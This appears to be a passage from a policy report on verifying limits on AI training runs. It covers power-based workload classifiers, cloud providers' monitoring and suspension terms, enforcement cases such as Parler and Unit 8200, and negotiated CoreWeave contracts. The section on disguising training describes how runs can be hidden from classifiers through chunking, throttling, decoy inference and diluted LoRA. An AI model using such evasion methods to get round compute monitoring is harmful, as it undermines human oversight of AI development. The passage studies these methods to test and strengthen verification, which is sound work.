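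Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other workloads. It worked almost as well with five seconds of measurements as with thirty. Its accuracy was usually above 90 per cent on types of data-centre chip it had not been trained on. However, classifiers trained only on consumer graphics cards often fell below 50 per cent on data-centre chips.

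Whether a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is acceptable depends on which customers the provider monitors. If 100 of its 10,000 customers were training models and the classifier judged each customer once, it would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 others, so three out of four flags would be false. If the provider first used billing records to select the 50 customers with enough chips to matter, it could expect one or two false alarms and could ask those customers what they were doing.

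The small size of the tests is a more serious weakness. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips per run, and their runs totalled about 117 chip-hours. The customer in the earlier example uses more than that every 15 seconds. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since the classifier identified at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training runs that used several chips, and a provider would also have network records. But tests on at most eight chips can't establish how often a classifier would fail on 30,000.

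Changes in developers' methods are also making training harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in the later stages of training, a model produces large numbers of answers and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights according to how good they are. Producing the answers is the same computation as serving a finished model, so an honest customer's training job may look like inference for much of the time. A treaty's drafters would have to define how much of this work counts towards its limit, because better measurements would not settle the question.

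### Training in disguise

Some features of training are difficult to hide. When a model answers a request, data passes through it once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An optimiser update then changes the weights. Repeating these phases creates a regular pattern in the chip's power draw.

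Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari reported such a test in June. Over five rounds, they designed ways of disguising training, improved the classifier, and looked for new weaknesses. The disguises included imitating cryptocurrency mining, slowing the chips, and mixing training with inference. They then trained the classifier without each of the 20 families of disguise in turn, and tested it on the family they had left out.

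Average accuracy on these unfamiliar disguises was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent with the ones the researchers had designed by studying the classifier's weaknesses. The 98.2 per cent figure is for the whole dataset. Accuracy fell below 90 per cent on five of the 20 families, and a customer determined to hide a run would choose one of those. On the most difficult, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

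Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current more closely. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second, in recordings of five seconds. With 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, they could separate training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that the classifier had not seen. They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways:

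| Disguise | Method | Detection by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detection after it had seen the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Split the optimiser update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | Slow the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution | Run decoy inference between training steps | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | Train a small set of added weights between stretches of decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

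LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves most of an existing model unchanged, so its optimiser updates are short and easy to miss. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule based on the brief dip in power during the update, which raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98 per cent. They chose the rule knowing which disguise they had to catch, so it may do less well against one designed to avoid it. LoRA is a poor way to train a large new model from scratch, because it can adjust only a small part of the model. The disguise that worked best in this test would therefore be least useful to the developers whom a limit of 10²⁶ operations is meant to restrain.

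The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, compared with openly adjusting all the weights of the same model. A developer that needed 72 million chip-hours for an open run would therefore need between 100 million and 234 million for a disguised one, and would have to explain an even larger bill. If the developer claimed to be serving a model to the public, the provider could check whether enough internet traffic entered and left the cluster. A developer can fake each of these signals, but faking them all together is harder than defeating one classifier.

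These results come from a single chip running fairly small models. Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every five-second recording of ordinary training contained at least one complete optimiser update. In a very large run, the updates may be further apart, so a provider would probably need longer recordings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents methods for recognising training from the power draw of a whole data centre. For lack of real measurements, the study used simulated power traces in which one large workload runs over a background of smaller ones. A provider with real records from such a data centre could test the methods on them.

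### Who controls the meter?

A classifier's accuracy depends on the measurements it receives. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or hardware. That assumption does not hold for bare metal, where the provider would normally need the customer's help to read the chip's own measurements. Heim and colleagues rated measurements of chip activity as hard to collect from bare-metal customers.

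The provider could write a clause requiring such customers to run its monitoring program. But a customer that controls the operating system could feed the program false readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a way around this for cases where neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. The method infers whether a chip is busy from timing and memory behaviour rather than from the manufacturer's counters. It produces statistical signs of activity but does not measure a total.

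The provider owns the cables, so a customer can change an external power probe's readings only by changing how the job runs. Installing a probe on every chip would be laborious, but a provider could start by probing a sample of machines without opening any customer files.

Yet close measurement can reveal more than the type of workload. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. AWS promises not to access customer content, and reconstructing a customer's weights from signals on a power cable would break that promise in substance, whatever the provider called the data. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second, which carries much less of this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a provider could discard most of the detail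 before storing anything. A monitoring clause should specify how often the provider takes readings and how long it keeps them.

### Managed model services

Some providers check for abuse in the requests that customers send to finished models. AWS reserves the right to run automated abuse detection on Bedrock to find harmful content, including possible violations of its own rules or those of the model's developer. If the system finds apparent child sexual abuse material, AWS may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports, or to another authority. AWS may also apply the system to many other products that use Bedrock internally.

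The clause contains no opt-out. AWS separately lets customers opt out of having their content used to improve certain AI services, but Bedrock isn't listed among those services, and opting out doesn't affect abuse detection.

As described earlier, Google may log a customer's prompts if its automated tools flag possible abuse. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that its staff could review suspected abuse. Customers could apply for an exemption from the storage and human review.

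All three schemes concern a model's prompts and responses. They come closest to covering training when a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's service. AWS promises not to access or use a customer's customised Bedrock model except as necessary to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding order. It does not expressly exclude fine-tuning examples from abuse detection, so they might be scanned. But abuse detection is designed to identify harmful material, so it would not flag a large fine-tuning job on harmless text.

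AWS's list of products to which abuse detection may apply includes an assistant that helps customers adapt models in SageMaker AI, its managed training service, but not SageMaker's training jobs. Abuse detection is even further from covering a developer that rents plain machines and brings its own software, because that developer's training data never passes through Bedrock.

The Bedrock clause also bears on the dispute over what AWS may open on rented machines. AWS wrote permission for abuse detection into the terms for Bedrock but wrote no equivalent for rented machines. This suggests that it saw a need to obtain customers' agreement before scanning what they submit, even though the clause describes abuse detection as "part of providing the Service", which could be read as evidence that AWS regards policing its customers as part of providing any service, including rented machines.

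## When may a provider suspend a job, and what happened when providers did?

A provider controls the machines, so it can stop a customer's job without reading the customer's files. AWS and Google also reserve broader rights to suspend service than to inspect content, and under their published terms a suspended customer can claim little afterwards.

### Grounds and notice

Under section 4.1 of its customer agreement, AWS may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, without first allowing time to correct the problem. Besides the security and liability grounds mentioned earlier, AWS may suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend a customer who materially breaches the agreement, fails to pay a bill or becomes insolvent.

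Google gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its AUP. It may suspend them immediately to protect its services or other customers, to comply with the law, or because it suspects that an outsider has accessed the account. It may also suspend them immediately for breaching the restrictions in section 3.3, such as the mining ban.

| | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension for breaking the AUP | At once, if the breach is material or another ground applies | After 24 hours without correction |
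| Suspension to comply with the law | No separate ground, but possible liability is enough | At once, on a reasonable belief that the law requires it |
| Termination for breach | After 30 days without correction, or at once if the breach cannot be remedied | The same, since September 2026 |
| Termination without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Termination for legal reasons | At once, to comply with the law or government requests | At once, if continuing would break the law or the customer has broken export or bribery law |

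An older edition of Microsoft's terms for its online services lets Microsoft suspend a customer for violating its acceptable use policy, but only as far as reasonably necessary. Microsoft must give reasonable notice, with no set number of hours, unless it believes an immediate suspension is required. A customer that broke the policy with one training cluster could cite the "reasonably necessary" limit to argue that Microsoft should leave its email and databases running. AWS and Google may suspend all or part of a customer's service, and neither promises to suspend only part when that would be enough.

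Read literally, Google's terms allow it to suspend a customer immediately for any AUP violation. Section 4.2 allows immediate suspension for a breach of section 3.3, regardless of the 24-hour rule, and section 3.3 forbids customers to use the services in violation of the AUP. A court would probably resist this reading, because the 24-hour rule would then almost never apply, but the customer would have to make that argument after its services had been suspended.

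The companies also need different degrees of certainty to suspend a customer. If a statute made providers liable for hosting unlicensed runs, AWS could suspend the customer with 40 million chip-hours from the earlier example because the job could expose it to liability, even without enough evidence to suspect a violation. Google could open a review of the same customer, but its 24-hour rule applies only to an actual violation. AWS might therefore find it easier to suspend the customer than to investigate it, while Google might find it easier to investigate.

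The 24-hour rule also works badly for training runs, because stopping a run does not correct the violation the way stopping a spam campaign does. A customer that stops a run after crossing a limit still has the model, or at least a copy saved partway through training. Google could ask the customer to delete the weights, but could not tell whether the customer had kept a copy elsewhere.

Termination could also destroy evidence. A customer who leaves AWS normally has 30 days to retrieve its content, provided it has paid its bills. The 30 days do not apply if AWS terminates for cause, to comply with the law or at a government's request. AWS could then delete the customer's saved models, which are the best evidence of what the customer trained. A verifier would have to ask AWS to preserve the content before asking it to terminate the customer's account.

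AWS may also end the agreement immediately, regardless of the customer's conduct, if a partner whose software or technology it uses withdraws or requires AWS to change how it provides that technology. A chip manufacturer that supplies such software could therefore, in principle, affect which customers AWS keeps, even though it has no contract with them.

### Google's changes of September 2026

The most dramatic item in ConductAtlas's summary of the 2 September revision is Google's right to charge for a full month if a customer has committed "Customer Malfeasance", which covers dishonesty and attempts to avoid fees. The clause applies only to payment plans for Google Workspace, Google's office software, so it doesn't affect a developer that rents chips.

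Google previously had to give a customer 30 days to cure a material breach before terminating on that ground. It may now terminate immediately, by written notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's breach cannot be cured. The customer has no matching right against Google. A training run that has already crossed a limit may well count as an incurable breach, for the reason given above, although the customer could reply that handing over or deleting the model would cure it.

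Google may also suspend some customers before they miss a payment. The new rule covers payment methods such as bank transfer, where authorisation comes after the customer starts the payment, and Google must reasonably determine that the customer may not pay. Google could use this rule to suspend a developer whose finances looked doubtful without proving anything about the developer's workload.

The revision did not change section 4, which contains the main suspension rules. ConductAtlas's automated summary of the 12 October version still gives the 24-hour period for AUP violations.

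### What can a suspended customer recover?

Google undertakes to explain the basis of an immediate suspension if the customer asks, unless the law prohibits this. Andrew Ayer, who runs a small company called SSLMate, wrote that nobody ever told him why his account was suspended or how to prevent it, according to Boing Boing (2025). Google restricted the account in May 2024, and because Ayer couldn't log in, he couldn't reach the information that Google's support staff needed to resolve the suspension. Google partly restored the account, suspended it again for a different reason, and then restored it without explanation. Further suspensions followed, and Google cited a violation of its terms for the last one. One of Ayer's customer integrations kept working throughout, although it used the same suspended project as the others.

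This is one customer's account about a small business, not a developer with thousands of chips and a dedicated account manager. But it shows that a promise to explain may help the customer little in practice, and that a suspension can disable the tools the customer needs to challenge it.

Damages are unlikely to cover a customer's losses from a wrongful suspension. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, or $1.44 million a day. It loses access to them halfway through a 100-day run and releases its model two months late. The release might have earned hundreds of millions of dollars, but both providers exclude liability for lost profits and revenues. AWS also excludes liability for the value of the customer's content and for the unavailability of its services. For other losses, each provider limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the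 relevant services in the previous 12 months.

After 50 days, this developer would have paid $72 million, so the cap alone wouldn't prevent a substantial award. The exclusions are the larger obstacle. The developer might claim the extra cost of renting replacement chips, but AWS would answer that this cost arose from the unavailability of its service. The customer also owes any charges AWS bills during a suspension and receives none of the usual downtime credits. AWS may choose to waive the charges if it doesn't reinstate the account. In October 2025, Google Cloud added a rule to its terms that it gives no refunds on termination unless the agreement or the law requires one.

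A customer might do better to seek an injunction ordering the provider to switch the machines back on. Google's terms expressly preserve the right to seek one. Most American customers would have to do so in California, while Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* replace or amend the governing-law clause for customers in certain other regions. AWS's arbitration clause complicates this option for American customers. Courts in the United States can often grant emergency relief while an arbitration is pending, but the clause's wording matters, and a court may hesitate to decide a question the parties have left to an arbitrator.

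Before granting a preliminary injunction, an American federal court usually asks whether the customer is likely to win the underlying case, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how the injunction would affect both sides, and whether it would serve the public interest. The liability exclusions may help the customer on the second point, because if they prevent it from recovering most of its loss, it can argue that damages are an inadequate remedy. The provider will reply that the customer accepted those limits when it signed up.

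A customer that wins an order enforcing the published terms might protect its job for only a month, because AWS and Google can each terminate on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Those terms therefore don't guarantee that a run planned for 100 days can finish. A developer that wants that guarantee needs a negotiated agreement in which the provider gives up or restricts its right to terminate without cause.

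### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's service, relying on its own business records and a newspaper's reporting. This is the closest precedent for a provider enforcing a usage rule against a powerful customer without reading the customer's content.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. According to a later AP report, published by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, internal Microsoft data linked several subscriptions to Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit. In May, Microsoft announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and engaged an outside firm, and had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense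 ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft (2025) also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, published more specific allegations. According to their report, the commander of Unit 8200 met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. The unit then allegedly used Microsoft products to build a system that collected millions of Palestinian civilians' phone calls a day, and stored the recordings in Microsoft data centres in Europe.

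Nine days later, Microsoft opened a formal review led by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. The company said its standard terms prohibited storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and promised to publish the factual findings when the review was complete.

On 25 September, while the review was still under way, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had examined records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened the ministry's content. They had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and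 of storage in the Netherlands.

Smith thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Because of those commitments, Microsoft could establish that the ministry was using a lot of storage in a particular place, but it could not check the central allegation directly and needed somebody else to describe what was stored there.

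Smith wrote that the evidence supported elements of the reporting and that Microsoft was acting to ensure compliance with its terms. He did not say the ministry had breached its contract, although SecurityWeek described the review as having found violations. Microsoft restricted the service without publicly claiming to have proved a violation, which matters for providers that must act on incomplete information. It had discussed the decision with the ministry beforehand.

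The effect on the customer seems to have been modest. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee and protest organiser, called it an unprecedented win but pointed out that most of the contract remained in place. The AP asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the same work to one of its hundreds of other subscriptions, and Microsoft would not answer.

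The customer may also have left before Microsoft acted. On the day of Smith's announcement, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. The suspension came 50 days after the article, which is quick for an investigation by an outside law firm but much longer than the unit reportedly took to move the data.

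### Parler and AWS

AWS acted much faster against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the service late the following night. Over the preceding weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it considered incitement to violence. It had concluded that Parler could not remove such posts reliably enough to comply with the AUP. AWS offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move elsewhere.

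Parler sued in federal court in Seattle on 11 January, claiming among other things that AWS owed it the 30 days their agreement gave either party to cure a material breach. The next clause, however, allowed AWS to terminate at once whenever it had a right to suspend. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. Because Parler had not denied violating the agreement, she thought its contract claim was unlikely to succeed. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured forcing AWS to host violent content. Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and sued in a state court instead.

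The ruling concerned only emergency relief, so it is weaker authority than a final judgment would be. It also concerned an earlier version of the AWS agreement. The current version allows immediate termination for cause only if the problem cannot be remedied or has lasted 30 days after the suspension. Parler would do somewhat better under this version, because AWS would have to give it time to fix its moderation before ending the contract. But AWS could still take the site offline in the meantime, and most of the harm to a website or a training run comes from the suspension.

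Parler's position was unusually weak because anyone could read the posts. A developer accused of exceeding a limit on training could dispute the provider's estimate of its utilisation, and a judge might find that dispute much harder to resolve in ten days.

### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 per cent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft did not have to investigate what Nayara was doing before it suspended services four days later, including email and the meeting and messaging program Teams.

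Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services. It argued that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to follow European sanctions. During the suspension, Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for email. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, and the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the suspension had been lawful.

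Microsoft does business in Europe, so it had reason to worry about European law even when the customer was Indian. Similarly, if Europe prohibited providers from supporting unlicensed AI training runs, a provider with European business might suspend a customer in a country that had never accepted that limit. Microsoft quickly reversed its suspension, which suggests that such suspensions may not last if the customer's own courts or government object, although Microsoft gave no detailed public account of why it did so.

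| | Parler | Nayara Energy | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Failure to remove incitement to violence, contrary to the AUP | European sanctions | Compliance with terms that prohibit mass surveillance |
| Speed | Little more than a day after notice | 4 days after the sanctions | 50 days after The Guardian's article |
| Extent | The whole service | Email, Teams and other services | Specified subscriptions |
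| Court outcome | Emergency order refused | No ruling on the suspension | None sought publicly |
| Reversal | None by AWS | Within about 8 days | None announced |

### Detection and discretion

In all three cases, the provider learned what it needed from outside the customer's private files. Parler's posts were public, Nayara's name appeared in a sanctions decision, and journalists had sources who knew about Unit 8200's recordings. Providers tended to suspend service faster when the facts were easier to establish.

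The Unit 8200 case also shows that a provider may learn little from usage data if it doesn't know what to look for. Microsoft presumably had records of the ministry's storage and AI consumption during its first review, which found no violation. A few months later, the same kind of records supported The Guardian's allegations, once reviewers knew which place, unit and purpose to check. A provider could start with its own billing records to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but it might need outside sources, as Microsoft did, to enforce a rule about a model's purpose.

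A provider that finds a violation does not have to act on it. AWS and Google both state in their terms that they *may* suspend, not that they must. Under Google's terms, the company also keeps any right it fails to exercise, and outsiders gain no benefit from the agreement unless it expressly grants one. Google could therefore tolerate a violation for a year and then suspend the customer, and a verifier could not sue under the contract to make it act sooner. Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

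Providers mostly have commercial reasons not to suspend a customer. A provider that suspended the developer in the earlier example would risk $1.44 million a day in revenue, and might have 30,000 connected chips idle until it found another customer. The suspension might also scare other developers into switching providers. Providers can still enforce their terms despite these risks, as Microsoft did against a defence ministry, but Microsoft acted after months of employee protests and while newspapers on several continents were following the story. A disputed estimate of a customer's FLOP count would attract less attention.

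Discretion can also hurt customers that have done nothing wrong. A provider that competes with its customers in AI could be quicker to find a security risk in a rival's cluster than in its own. AWS must determine its grounds for suspension *reasonably*, so a rival could dispute the decision, but only after losing access to the machines. A law that required suspension in defined circumstances would reduce both risks, because the provider would have less room to avoid suspending a valuable customer or to single out a rival.

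### Moving the job elsewhere

Suspension stops a job only if the customer cannot continue it elsewhere. Parler was back online with a smaller provider in mid-February 2021, about five weeks after AWS suspended it, and Nayara found a new email service within days. Unit 8200 reportedly moved a very large archive before anyone suspended its service.

A training job is small enough to move quickly. In the earlier example, the model has 400 billion parameters and the training text has 15 trillion tokens. A complete saved state, including the figures the optimiser needs to resume, takes up roughly 14 bytes per parameter in a common setup, or 5.6 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy that in about 75 minutes. The text, at around four bytes per token, comes to 60 terabytes and would take a little over 13 hours. The customer could therefore move both within Google's 24-hour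 correction period, and would need to move only the saved state if it already had the text elsewhere.

Immediate suspension is harder to escape, because if the provider blocks access to storage as well as to the chips, the developer can't retrieve its saved training state. A careful developer would keep recent copies with another company. It would then lose a few hours of training progress and the time it took to find new machines.

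Finding replacement chips is the difficult part for a suspended AI developer. Parler needed ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies rent out. A developer with 30,000 chips needs a similar number in one place, with fast links between them, and few providers are likely to have that much capacity free at short notice. Losing five weeks, as Parler did, would use up about a third of a 100-day run. Developers that already rent from several providers or own some of their machines are best protected, and these tend to be the largest.

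A suspended customer's new provider may not know about the suspension. Neither AWS's nor Google's main agreement requires the company to warn other providers about a customer it has dropped, and confidentiality or privacy rules may stop it from doing so.

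## Do the published terms govern the largest training runs?

The clauses described so far bind customers who accept them online. A developer that spends billions of dollars with a provider usually negotiates its own contract, and the few such contracts that are public restrict the provider much more than published terms do.

Google's exemption for customers with offline agreements applies account by account. A developer that later opened a second account by accepting the standard terms online might therefore have one cluster under its negotiated agreement and another under the published terms.

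AWS's service terms refer to the customer agreement or any "other agreement" governing the customer's use, so AWS apparently means the terms to apply to customers with negotiated agreements too. Those customers could still have to answer AWS's compliance questions, unless their contracts remove that duty.

In 2017 a company filed AWS's click-through agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an exhibit, which suggests that a business can depend on AWS and still accept the standard terms rather than negotiate its own.

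### Two contracts from CoreWeave

CoreWeave, one of the specialised clouds, also has published *Terms of Service* (2022), which bind customers as soon as they create an account. But it has also filed negotiated agreements with the SEC, including a *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, and another with OpenAI, signed in May 2025. The OpenAI agreement covers bare-metal machines.

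| | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect customer data | As necessary to provide the services, or as the law requires | Only to comply with the law or a binding official demand |
| Record use | CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use and compile statistics | Only statistics about CoreWeave's own performance |
| Disclose to authorities | Under legal compulsion, and to deal with fraud, security or technical problems | Only under legal compulsion |
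| Suspend | For emergency maintenance, network security, official demands or non-payment | For official demands, agreed outages, events beyond CoreWeave's control or non-payment |
| Respond to an AUP violation | May terminate if the breach is material and Meta does not correct it | May not terminate |

Under the Meta agreement, CoreWeave may use its statistics for any internal business purpose, as long as they do not identify Meta, so it could probably run a workload classifier for its own planning. This permission would not cover a report to a verifier that named Meta.

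OpenAI obtained much tighter limits from CoreWeave. CoreWeave may record capacity utilisation and security events, but its statistics must not be "sufficient to enable the discovery of" OpenAI's confidential information. That information includes whatever CoreWeave learns "through inspection or observation", so it clearly covers figures CoreWeave measures itself, which Google's standard terms leave in doubt. The date and size of an unreleased model's training run are surely confidential, so measurements detailed enough to reveal them would breach the contract. CoreWeave still knows how many machines OpenAI has reserved, since it has to bill for them.

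CoreWeave also promises not to try to derive the "underlying algorithms" of anything in OpenAI's environment. That would rule out reconstructing a model from signals on a power cable. It is less clear whether the promise rules out workload classification, since recognising that a chip is training something is not the same as working out the algorithm, but OpenAI could argue that it does.

Under both contracts, CoreWeave has no obligation to search customer data for information subject to legal requirements. Under the OpenAI contract, it also has no *right* to do so. OpenAI may probe CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses, provided it hands over the results.

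### If OpenAI trained a model unlawfully

Suppose the United States banned unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI started one on CoreWeave's machines. If AWS's or Google's published terms applied, the run would violate the acceptable use policy (AUP) and the provider could suspend OpenAI. CoreWeave's AUP for OpenAI is not public, but even if it bans illegal activity, CoreWeave's only remedy for unlawful use is an indemnity, which would require OpenAI to cover third-party claims against CoreWeave. The contract expressly bars CoreWeave from terminating for such use.

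CoreWeave could suspend the run if a court or law-enforcement order expressly required it, or if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave made a legally binding demand. It would have to tell OpenAI immediately, unless the law forbade this, and resume service as soon as possible. If the suspension was due to a court or law-enforcement order, CoreWeave would also have to cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order. An informal government request would not be enough, although AWS's published terms allow it to terminate a customer on that basis. A demand from an international verifier would not be enough either, unless national law made it binding on CoreWeave.

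The statute might be enough without an order. CoreWeave may suspend service because of *force majeure*, an event outside its control, and the definition includes "government actions or restrictions" that it cannot reasonably circumvent. If the statute prohibited providers from hosting unlicensed runs, CoreWeave would have a good argument for suspension. OpenAI could reply that the definition covers only unforeseeable events, and that a law that took a year to pass was foreseeable. If the statute bound only developers, CoreWeave's argument would be much weaker, because it could still lawfully supply the machines.

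Meta has less protection. Any use that violates applicable law breaches its agreement with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave may terminate for a material breach that Meta fails to correct in time. But illegality alone is not a ground for suspension, so a run could continue during the correction period.

Even terminating the OpenAI agreement might not stop OpenAI's machines quickly. Whichever side terminates it, CoreWeave must generally keep providing the services for a transition period so that OpenAI can move its work elsewhere.

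### What the filings leave out

CoreWeave redacted the minimum length of that transition period, the correction periods, the caps on liability and the list of claims for which OpenAI must indemnify it. Part of that list can be inferred from the liability clause, which describes the indemnity as covering unlawful use and AUP violations and exempts it from the cap.

The missing documents are a bigger problem than the missing numbers. Each agreement lists an AUP and security standards among its exhibits, but neither filing reproduces them. In both contracts, the order forms, which specify the machines and the price, override everything else. An order form could therefore add or remove a monitoring right without the public knowing. Meta later agreed to buy up to $14.2 billion of computing power, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). If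 that deal falls under the 2023 agreement, its order form may have changed any of the clauses described above.

CoreWeave has negotiated other agreements as well. A CoreWeave loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha refers to a separate master agreement with OpenAI, dated 7 March 2025. Law Insider's *Common use of Account Usage Clause in Contracts* lists three CoreWeave master agreements that share a clause with OpenAI's bare-metal contract. OpenAI's bare-metal terms may be typical of what CoreWeave's largest customers get, or they may be the best any customer obtained.

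SEC rules also determine which contracts become public. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, explains that a company need not file a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends substantially on that contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are so large that they will rarely depend that heavily on one cloud customer. The filed contracts therefore come mostly from smaller providers, whose biggest customers had unusual bargaining power. In November 2025, The Information reported a seven-year, $38 billion deal between AWS and OpenAI. Its terms are not public, and AWS may have conceded much less to OpenAI than CoreWeave did.

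CoreWeave may not include the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in an SEC filing without OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold.

### Dedicated clusters and leased buildings

Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, also rents from smaller ones. Nebius (2025) announced that it would supply Microsoft with dedicated capacity at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. IREN (2025) agreed to provide Microsoft with Nvidia chips for five years at its campus in Childress, Texas, where they will fill four data centres, according to TechInformed. The companies' announcements about these contracts mostly cover money and delivery dates, so they add little to the evidence on monitoring.

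Regardless of the contract terms, the physical arrangement affects how much a provider can monitor. A customer with a dedicated bare-metal cluster can schedule its own jobs and keep its own logs. The provider's staff still replace broken parts, as CoreWeave's do for OpenAI, but a repair ticket shows which chip failed, not what it was computing.

Dedicated machines also weaken one of the usual grounds for suspension, danger to other customers' systems, because a customer with its own cluster can harm fewer others.

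A customer's power use is easier to measure, though, when that customer occupies a whole building, because the building's electricity meter records only their consumption. The provider could use that reading to estimate the most computation the site might have performed.

Nebius might still not know who the developer was. If Microsoft used its capacity in Vineland to run another company's job, Nebius's contract would be with Microsoft, and only Microsoft would have a contract with the developer. CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta reduce this problem by forbidding them to rent out the services without CoreWeave's consent.

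A company can also lease data-centre space and install its own chips. The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and knows roughly how much electricity the tenant uses. It does not own the computers, so it does not bill for chip-hours and may not know how many chips the racks contain. The contract is a lease, so none of the cloud terms discussed here apply. To stop a training run, the landlord might have to cut the power or lock the tenant out.

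### The cost of switching off a large customer

Large customers often commit to pay for several years, whether or not they use all the capacity, and providers rely on these commitments to build data centres. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius up to $17.39 billion, about 40 per cent of it upfront as Nebius delivers the machines and the rest in monthly invoices until October 2031, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). Nebius planned to finance the expansion partly with debt backed by the contract, according to RCR Wireless' *Nebius, Microsoft ink AI infra agreement for up to $19.4B* (2025). IREN agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of chips and equipment for its $9.7 billion Microsoft contract. A provider that borrowed against such a contract and then suspended the customer could lose the income it needed to repay its lenders.

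The CoreWeave contracts protect some of the provider's revenue when it terminates or suspends service. If CoreWeave terminates the Meta agreement for cause, Meta owes the fees for the remaining term, minus what CoreWeave earns by reselling the capacity. OpenAI normally stops paying during a suspension, but the fees continue if CoreWeave suspends under an official order or demand and OpenAI's breach of the agreement is the sole cause. They do not continue during *force majeure*. CoreWeave would therefore have a financial reason to wait for an order rather than rely on the statute alone.

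CoreWeave also has some financial protection if its customers leave capacity unused. Nvidia must buy that capacity under an agreement that runs through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

Under the contract, CoreWeave could enforce an order against a clear violation without losing much money, but it might in practice have to collect billions of dollars from a customer that denied the breach. If it suspended OpenAI without an order, based on its own estimate of a FLOP count, CoreWeave would itself be in breach. Multi-year payments therefore strongly deter suspension when the facts are disputed, but less so when a regulator has already decided.

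Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, are easier to leave. According to SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus sites, but either side may terminate on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore end the contracts without proving that Anthropic had done anything wrong. The notice period would still cover most of the 100-day training run in the earlier examples, and SpaceX would give up about $41 million a day in payments.

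### Which developers does a cloud contract reach?

A cloud contract can reach a training run only if the developer rents the machines from somebody else. The main American developers differ widely in this respect:

| Developer | Where its computing comes from | What a cloud contract reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Mainly its own data centres | Little or nothing |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Its own Colossus sites | Nothing at those sites |
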